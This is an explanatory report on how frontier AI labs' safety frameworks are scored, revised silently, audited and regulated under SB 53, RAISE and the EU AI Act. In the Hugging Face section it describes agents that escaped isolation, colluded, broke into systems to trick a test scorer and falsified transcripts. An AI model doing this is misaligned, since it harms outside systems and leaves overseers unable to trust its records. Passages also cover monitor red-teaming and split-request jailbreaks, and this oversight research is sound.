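A checklist score describes a single version of a framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) measured how much a reader would learn about a revision from the lab's own account of it, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu collected 43 versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks and followed 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

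A change counted as material if it altered at least one of six things: the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds the lab, what the lab will disclose, or what follows from a result. Each material change then received one of three labels:

- Announced: the account tells the reader that this commitment, or a class of commitments that includes it, changed in this direction.
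- Partially announced: the account mentions the commitment or its class, but not what happened to it.
- Silent: the account doesn't mention the change even in general terms.

Microsoft made 21 material changes in its 2026 revision. It announced 3 of them, partially announced 5, and did not announce 13. The share of unannounced changes is 62% (13 of 21), or 86% (18 of 21) if partial announcements count as unannounced.

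Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account from the company. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 64% were silent under the strict reading and 30% under the lenient one. For example, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress to illustrate a threshold for automated AI research. The next version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

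Zhu also recorded whether each change made a commitment stronger or weaker. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Under the strict reading, companies made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment, and the difference ran in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu doesn't infer that companies hid the changes on purpose, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what is new. Whatever the reason, readers who rely on the announcement are more likely to miss these changes than ones that strengthen a commitment.

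Companies that listed more individual changes tended to have lower rates of silent changes, while the account's word count was more weakly related to the rate. With only eight pairs, neither result is precise. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments in version 3.0, but 58 of that revision's 86 material changes were still silent under the strict reading.

The coding is the study's main weakness. Claude models did the first pass, and no human coded the changes independently of the author. Anthropic makes Claude, and its framework is in the sample. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, their agreement with the final labels on what companies had announced was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced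 or only partially announced. The coders agreed 94% of the time on whether the account pointed to a change at all, so the lenient figure of 30% is more dependable than the strict figure of 64%.

The unit of counting also affects the result. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The headline figures leave out the companies at both extremes of openness. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate from 64% to 71%. Anthropic published redlines for five revisions, and Zhu treats a redlined revision as having no silent changes. Zhu checked one of these revisions and found all five of its material changes marked. A redline shows what changed but not which changes are important, and a lab could weaken every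 commitment in its framework and still have a silent rate of zero.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies on expert judgement for its index. For the summer 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. They organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside researchers and governance experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

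| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The panel can consider matters that no framework contains, including lawsuits, incidents and lobbying. It can also penalise companies that publish nothing, so Mistral comes last here instead of being left out of the ranking. However, readers can't reconstruct a grade, because reviewers chose their own weights within each area, not every reviewer graded every area, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. OpenAI's score of 2.28 also appears as a C in the results table but as a C+ in the accompanying text.

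Some indicators measure agreement or cooperation with campaigners as well as safety. The institute assesses companies on whether they answered its own survey, which only five of the nine did, and on whether they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A careful company could object to that statement. However, these are only two of the ten indicators on information sharing and can't explain the large differences in overall scores.

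The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify most of what companies report and has difficulty telling a secretive company from a careless one. The economic models described earlier show when a reader should treat the two alike, but the panel has no fixed rule for deciding when to do so.

### Counting words and categories

Wilfley and colleagues studied language instead of commitments. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dated between December 2015 and July 2025, and counted how often 75 concepts appeared each year. They also read the passages that mentioned ethics to see how the word was used.

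Only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, the articles mentioned ethics 7 times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 used the word "ethics" in the main text. Ethics came up more often in research publications, in 31 of the 180 the team reviewed. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has narrowed the discussion to safety and risk and largely avoids the vocabulary that academics and campaigners use.

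The study's counts show a real change in emphasis, but they are weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. A company that writes about "child safety" may be dealing with a problem that another would call ethical. Raw yearly totals also rise when a company publishes more. Some words have several meanings, too. The count for "policy" reached 143 in 2017, probably because engineers use the word for the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions. The study covers only one company, so it can't show whether OpenAI's rivals write differently.

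Researchers at Stanford University use a simpler test in their Foundation Model Transparency Index, which records whether developers have published particular types of information. The first edition, in 2023, checked ten developers against 100 indicators on subjects including training data, computing power and how people use the models. Transparency improved at first and then declined, according to Zhu's summary of the index. Buyers can use a low score to work out which questions to ask a supplier. A company with a high score has disclosed many types of information, but some of it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The index also doesn't track whether companies later change what they published without saying so.

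### How the rankings compare

Five labs appear in all three methods that cover most of the industry. The last column of the table below is calculated from Zhu's counts for each revision, and a lower figure is better.

| Lab | Checklist score for framework | Panel's grade for framework | Panel's overall score | Silent changes, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 2.66 | 62% |
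| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 | 63% |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 1.32 | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 | No account published |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on every measure, and xAI is last or missing. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI. If SaferAI overlooked something important, the institute's panel may have overlooked it too. The two groups read different texts in at least one case, Anthropic's policy, though both ranked the company first. SaferAI scored version 2.2, which still contained the promise to pause, while the panel had version 3.0 and criticised the company for dropping the promise.

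The order of OpenAI and Anthropic in the last column means little. Anthropic's figure leaves out its five redlined revisions, and including them would lower it. The gap between the two companies is also small compared with the uncertainty in the coding.

The most instructive disagreement between the rankings is over Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta scores one point higher on the checklist, but the panel ranked Google DeepMind higher, as did AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard that gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other rankings credit safety research and model cards, which the checklist does not count. The checklist is therefore more useful to a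 customer who wants to know what a lab has promised, and the broader scorecards are more useful to one who wants to know how much safety work it has published.

The lead also depends on how the score is weighted. If the treatment of risks counted for a third of the checklist score instead of a quarter, Google DeepMind would move ahead of Meta.

### Documents and conduct

None of these studies tests whether labs with higher scores behave more carefully. Stelling and colleagues leave that question to future work and warn that their method can underrate a company that takes strong precautions but writes little about them, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them.

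They cite xAI as an example of a broken promise, because it committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. They also found that companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Smaller developers may have useful practices that the leaders could copy, but they may also be under less pressure to act on what they write, which makes an ambitious document easier to publish.

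The Future of Life Institute found a similar gap in whistleblowing, where its reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud were inconsistent with the companies' policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising it. An employee deciding whether to report a danger would learn more from that case than from the policy.

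The index's panel graded frameworks separately from "current harms", which covers safety benchmarks, safeguards and real incidents, so readers can roughly compare documents with outcomes. The five labs that have published frameworks rank in almost the same order on both, from Anthropic at the top to xAI at the bottom. This is some evidence that better documents go with better conduct. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework, both received a C− for current harms, ahead of Meta's D− and xAI's F.

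Even the agreement among the five labs has other possible explanations. The same reviewers may have graded both areas, and a good impression of a company in one area could have influenced its grade in the other. Benchmarks also make up part of the grade for current harms, and Ren and colleagues showed that many safety benchmarks track general capability. A rich and technically strong lab may score well on benchmarks and employ people who write thorough frameworks, but neither would show that the lab is careful.

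Because the checklist scores text, a lab could raise its score by hiring a good policy writer. In principle it could copy its rivals' best passages and reach 54%. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to make these commitments public, and that vague ones leave outsiders with nothing to check. They also accept that flexible wording may suit a young field where nobody yet knows which precautions work. In their view, current frameworks are more useful to labs for their own learning than to outsiders trying to scrutinize them.

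In California, a lab that copies a rival's specific promises without intending to keep them risks a fine. This makes copying less attractive, so a high score is more informative than it was when every framework was voluntary. The effect is weaker for Anthropic because SaferAI scored its voluntary policy, not its compliance framework.

Researchers could test the link directly by listing a lab's dated promises and recording which ones it kept. They could check some from outside the lab, such as a promise to publish a system card on the day of a model's release. To check most of the others, including promises that the lab would run its tests on schedule and that its executives would follow the results, they would need access to the lab's records and staff.

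## Having a lab's claims checked by outsiders

Most of a lab's safety promises concern work inside the company, so what an outsider can confirm depends on what the lab lets her see. Her access can range from reading published documents to auditing the company's practices and records. More access lets her check more claims, but as long as checking is voluntary, more access also makes her more dependent on the lab's goodwill.

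### Five degrees of access

From a lab's publications, a careful reader can confirm what the lab promised, whether it later changed the wording, and whether it published a system card with the model, but not whether it ran a test as described. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

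Testing a released model requires only an account. An outsider can confirm that the product refuses a particular request, or show that a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Such tests refute a claim of strong safeguards more easily than they confirm one, because a tester who fails to break the safeguards may have lacked skill or time. Refusals also hide what the model could do without its safeguards, so the tester learns little about whether it has reached a capability threshold. Results can go out of date within days, since the lab can change the filters around a model without renaming it. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only this level of access.

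Before release, a lab can give outside testers several versions of a model and let them switch off its filters. The testers can then check claims about capability, as Irregular did for GPT-5.3-Codex, while the lab still has time to respond. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But testers can't confirm that customers will get the version they examined, or that executives took the results into account. They may also miss abilities that emerge only with more elaborate prompting than they had time to try.

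Embedded evaluators work inside a lab for a time, with access to its staff and internal systems. They can test claims that no customer could, such as a claim that the lab would notice its own agents misbehaving. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Such an exercise can't rule out others, and embedded evaluators can't vouch for models or records that the lab hasn't shown them.

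A full audit covers the company as well as its models. Auditors examine decision records, security and computing use, and they interview staff. They can compare published results with the lab's own files and check whether executives followed the release rules in the safety framework. Confirming that the rules are good enough is harder, because existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards to audit against. An audit may therefore establish only that a company followed weak rules. A determined company could also deceive its auditors unless they had far deeper access than labs now offer.

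### Why careful labs lose when nobody checks

Brundage and 47 coauthors want audits of this last kind to become normal. They argue that publication can't replace them, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also argue that careful labs lose out when nobody checks. A careful lab spends more on safety than a less cautious rival that can make similar claims. Economists call this **adverse selection**, in which good products leave the market because buyers can't tell them from bad ones.

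Suppose customers would pay $10 extra per unit for a careful lab's service, and the safeguards cost $6 per unit. If customers can't tell the labs apart and think half of them are careful, they will pay every lab $5 extra. A careful lab then loses $1 on each unit, while a careless one gains $5. Some careful labs cut their safeguards or leave, customers become more suspicious, and the premium falls further.

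An audit that reliably identified careful labs would reverse this. If it cost $2 per unit, a careful lab would keep $2 of its $10 premium after paying for the audit and $6 of safeguards, and a careless lab would get no premium. If the audit cost more than $4, the careful lab would do better to drop both the audit and the safeguards. These figures are invented, but they show why cheaper audits could matter as much as stricter ones.

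The market argument for audits is weaker when the harm falls on strangers. A company buying a coding assistant may not pay extra to prevent a biological attack. Brundage and colleagues accept that market pressure has limits, since some labs don't depend on business customers and others may profit in the short term from cutting corners. They also warn that if only some labs submit to audits, those labs bear the cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. They therefore want governments to require audits when buying AI for uses such as health and defence, and discuss a broader legal duty.

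Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, test products or insure AI risks, and these organisations could gain business from the proposal. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, although whether the adverse selection argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it.

### Four levels of assurance

The word "audited" could describe three weeks of testing or several years of continuous inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026.

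| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
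| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal safety documents, sample logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, and authority to examine any process | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
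| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, she might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion covers one system over a short period and relies on the company's description of that system. At AAL-2, she might report that she reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule. She would need AAL-4 to rule out serious deception by a company determined to cheat.

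Higher levels also reduce the risk that auditors are right about the system they examined but wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditors examine a well-controlled product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company, like the internal agent in the Medicare breach.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or a setting after the audit.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but help with it when a user splits the request into innocent-looking pieces.
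- The public product is secure, but the company stores the model's weights carelessly.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. A reader should therefore check which model version and settings an audit covered, as well as its date.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025, among the first audits at AAL-1. A shortage of people is one obstacle to going further. They estimate that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR employed between 21 and 50 people.

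### What outsiders added after the Hugging Face breach

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and two outside organisations published their own reports. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

The investigators estimated the scale of the incident from the agents' own records. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

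The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises OpenAI's first account, in which the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They already had a way to produce passing answers but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

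Better protection for the answers might prevent theft, but it wouldn't stop agents that already have the answers from hiding how they got them. The investigators found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples were small experiments, but they matter to anyone who relies on such records to judge a model's behaviour.

About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, but the other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had switched off that model's cyber filters for the test. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not investigate this.

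The investigators' access improved because they complained about its limits. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can't show how many agents used the message board without attacking anyone. After the investigators wrote in their drafts that the evidence had gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, some of which were in the earlier set.

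The investigators then tested whether their set of transcripts was missing anything important. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they concluded that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Few outside readers of a safety disclosure can check for omissions in this way.

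OpenAI still controlled much of the investigation. It set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's planned repairs were adequate. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or verify its claims, so METR's investigation was not an independent check of that report. The investigators could question OpenAI's researchers, and spoke to nine in some depth, but they could not run the main model or search the company's systems themselves.

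OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text except a high-level account of the investigation's scope and terms. METR stated that it had noted in the report every removal that was important to its conclusions. One of these removals concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model.

The investigators also had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in the time available, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR did not notice it lying but could not rule that out.

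Critics objected more to the terms of the investigation than to its findings. One LessWrong reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The reader suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently severe incidents if companies won't grant it voluntarily. METR itself called the exercise an excellent precedent. Such an exercise can greatly improve on the company's own account and still be a poor substitute for an investigator the company can't refuse.

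### When the lab chooses its checker

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting scandals showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that specialised in frontier labs would struggle to stay below those limits because there are so few such labs.

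METR avoids part of the problem by accepting no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though labs have provided access and free use of their models. For the Hugging Face investigation, the free use was worth roughly $400,000. It was used for the analysis and didn't pay METR's staff, so it is a weaker incentive than a fee.

METR still needs labs to invite it back. In its Hugging Face report, METR acknowledges that its investigators worried about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

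Similar pressures affected an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies, though a customer choosing between them would want such comparisons. A reader commenting below the report says a footnote acknowledges that any company could have left the process silently.

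### The Gujarat trial

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat directly tested what happens when polluting factories stop choosing and paying their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the regulator.

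The system's written rules were strict. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. Yet factories could buy a report for less than the cost of taking the readings properly, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The trial included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half the factories in each region for a new system with four parts:

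- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit.
- They sent a technical agency to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factories.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to how closely their reports matched the repeated readings.

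The remaining factories kept the old system. The researchers later had the same agencies repeat readings at a random sample of these factories too, to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The new system raised reported pollution by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations relative to the repeated readings, which closed 50% to 70% of that gap.

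Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared those auditors' reports across the two groups. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visit, factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest ones cut back. Duflo and colleagues note that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. More honest audits may do less to change an AI lab's conduct if nobody penalises a bad result.

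The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The proposals from Brundage and colleagues adopt some of the Gujarat remedies more fully than others.

| Gujarat remedy | Closest proposal for AI audits |
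|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Standard contracts to make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor; independently selected teams only at AAL-4 |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Fees that don't depend on the findings; payment from someone other than the lab required at AAL-3 |
| Unannounced repeat readings | An oversight body that inspects auditors, possibly by having another auditor repeat the work |
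| Pay linked to accuracy | No direct equivalent, but auditors could face fines or lose their accreditation |

At the two lower levels, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for now, a lab could still choose and pay its auditor. They consider this a serious risk and want progress on other payment models by the end of 2026, but they don't yet recommend one. Their options include a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers or large customers.

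Repeat checks would also be harder for AI than for factories. A second inspector in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same place, but a second AI auditor could not measure the chance of a catastrophe, although she could rerun a test or compare a published result with the lab's files. Rewarding auditors for agreeing with each other about that chance might encourage them to give the conventional answer. The Gujarat approach fits factual claims best, such as whether a lab ran a test on the date it gave or followed its own release rule.

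### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators embedded in frontier labs, and Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same.

By early November, outsiders had done some of this work at both companies. The three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to the pledge. At Anthropic, METR had reviewed two sections of the August risk report, one on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. METR doesn't link these projects to the September pledges in its summaries, and reviewing a report doesn't give a reviewer a permanent place inside the company.

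Temporary embedding also began before the pledges. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in May, describes a tester who had recently spent three weeks inside Anthropic. The test at OpenAI is therefore better evidence of temporary embedding spreading to another lab than of either company now having a permanent evaluator.

A permanent evaluator could examine the three subjects that METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes: whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, whether a lab's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable models. Outsiders can learn little about any of these from a released product.

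A reader judging whether a lab has kept its pledge needs to know who chose the evaluator, how long she can stay, which systems she can examine, and whether she can publish criticism without the lab's approval. A lab that can end the arrangement at will keeps much of the power that Gujarat's factories lost over their auditors. Labs can publish these terms without revealing secrets about their models. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing, and it could do the same for its agreements with the evaluators it lets inside.

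## How regulators use safety disclosures

An outside evaluator can examine a lab only on terms the lab accepts. Regulators have more power because the law may let them demand documents, fine a lab for false ones and occasionally force it to withdraw a model.

A voluntary statement can have legal consequences in several ways. A legislature can require companies to keep the promises they publish, as California's has. Officials can treat a false safety claim as deception under consumer laws that long predate frontier AI. Investigators can also use a company's account of an accident as evidence against it, even if the company had no duty to publish one.

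### California's SB 53, step by step

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk, do what they have described and tell the truth about it. It doesn't ban any model. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, sees the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

A developer's duties under the law depend on how much computing power it uses in training and on its revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large developers, but smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information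 about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that evades its developer's or user's control, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

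A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of models it uses internally. The law requires the developer to describe its approach to each subject but sets no standard for that approach. A developer could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by describing a very small role for them. The developer must review the framework every year. It can make material changes without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

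A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Lending a model to outside testers or using it inside the company doesn't count as a release, so an internal model needs no public report. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that it gives the office in writing. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them.

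Incident reports have the strictest deadlines but also a demanding definition. The 15-day limit applies only to a "critical safety incident", which has four types:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
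- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The known harm from the attack on Hugging Face was a breach of computer systems, not a death or injury, so only the last type seems likely to apply. A regulator could argue that it does, citing the falsified records that METR later found. OpenAI could answer that its agents mostly exploited software flaws and that breaking into a system isn't the same as deceiving the agents' developer. If the incident qualified, the 15 days began when OpenAI discovered it. They ended on 4 August if counted from 20 July, when the company identified its own agents.

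SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must generally describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

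Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Large developers have annual revenues above $500 million, so one maximum fine would cost any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A California Assembly analysis calls the law "a very light-touch approach". Legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

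### How officials would find a violation

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so officials have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions.

The law makes whistleblowing safer, but only for staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or federal authorities. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test would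 have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticises SB 53 more broadly because, unlike SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, it doesn't prohibit the release of models that fail defined safety tests. The paper also points out that financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash and nutritional labels haven't ended obesity. These examples show that disclosure isn't sufficient, but not that it had no effect, because nobody knows how much worse the outcomes would have been without it.

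### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other governments have adopted similar duties but differ on who receives the information and how quickly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that governments agree on the broad outlines but disagree about definitions and scope. New York's version is the RAISE Act. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it also apply to companies that don't sign. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The fines in the table are those of the Act.

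| | What the developer provides, and to whom | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | To the public: framework and transparency reports. To the Office of Emergency Services: summaries of internal risks, and incident reports | Transparency report by release; summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
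| New York, RAISE Act | To the public: a more detailed framework. To the state: incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | To the EU's AI Office: framework, a report on each model, and incident reports | Model report normally by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

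Illinois's SB 315 differs most on verification, because it adds independent audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis. Illinois officials should therefore be able to compare a lab's claims with an outsider's findings, while California officials may have only the lab's documents unless someone complains. How much the audits add will depend on who chooses the auditors and what they can see.

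The EU relies more on confidential reporting. Its AI Office receives a detailed report on each model, and the public may see only a summary. Its fines are also much larger. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after SB 53 took effect and treated it, as a precaution, as having High cyber capability. Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports both sides. The accusation has four steps:

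1. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, such as a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities, once a model reaches High in cybersecurity.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.
3. OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before deployment.
4. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework.

OpenAI rejected the first step, saying the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

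The disagreement is over whether High cyber capability alone triggers the safeguards or the model must also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI needed the safeguards if capability alone is enough; otherwise, the answer depends on how OpenAI tested for autonomy. The company relied on proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and has said that it lacks a definitive test. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since the company's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

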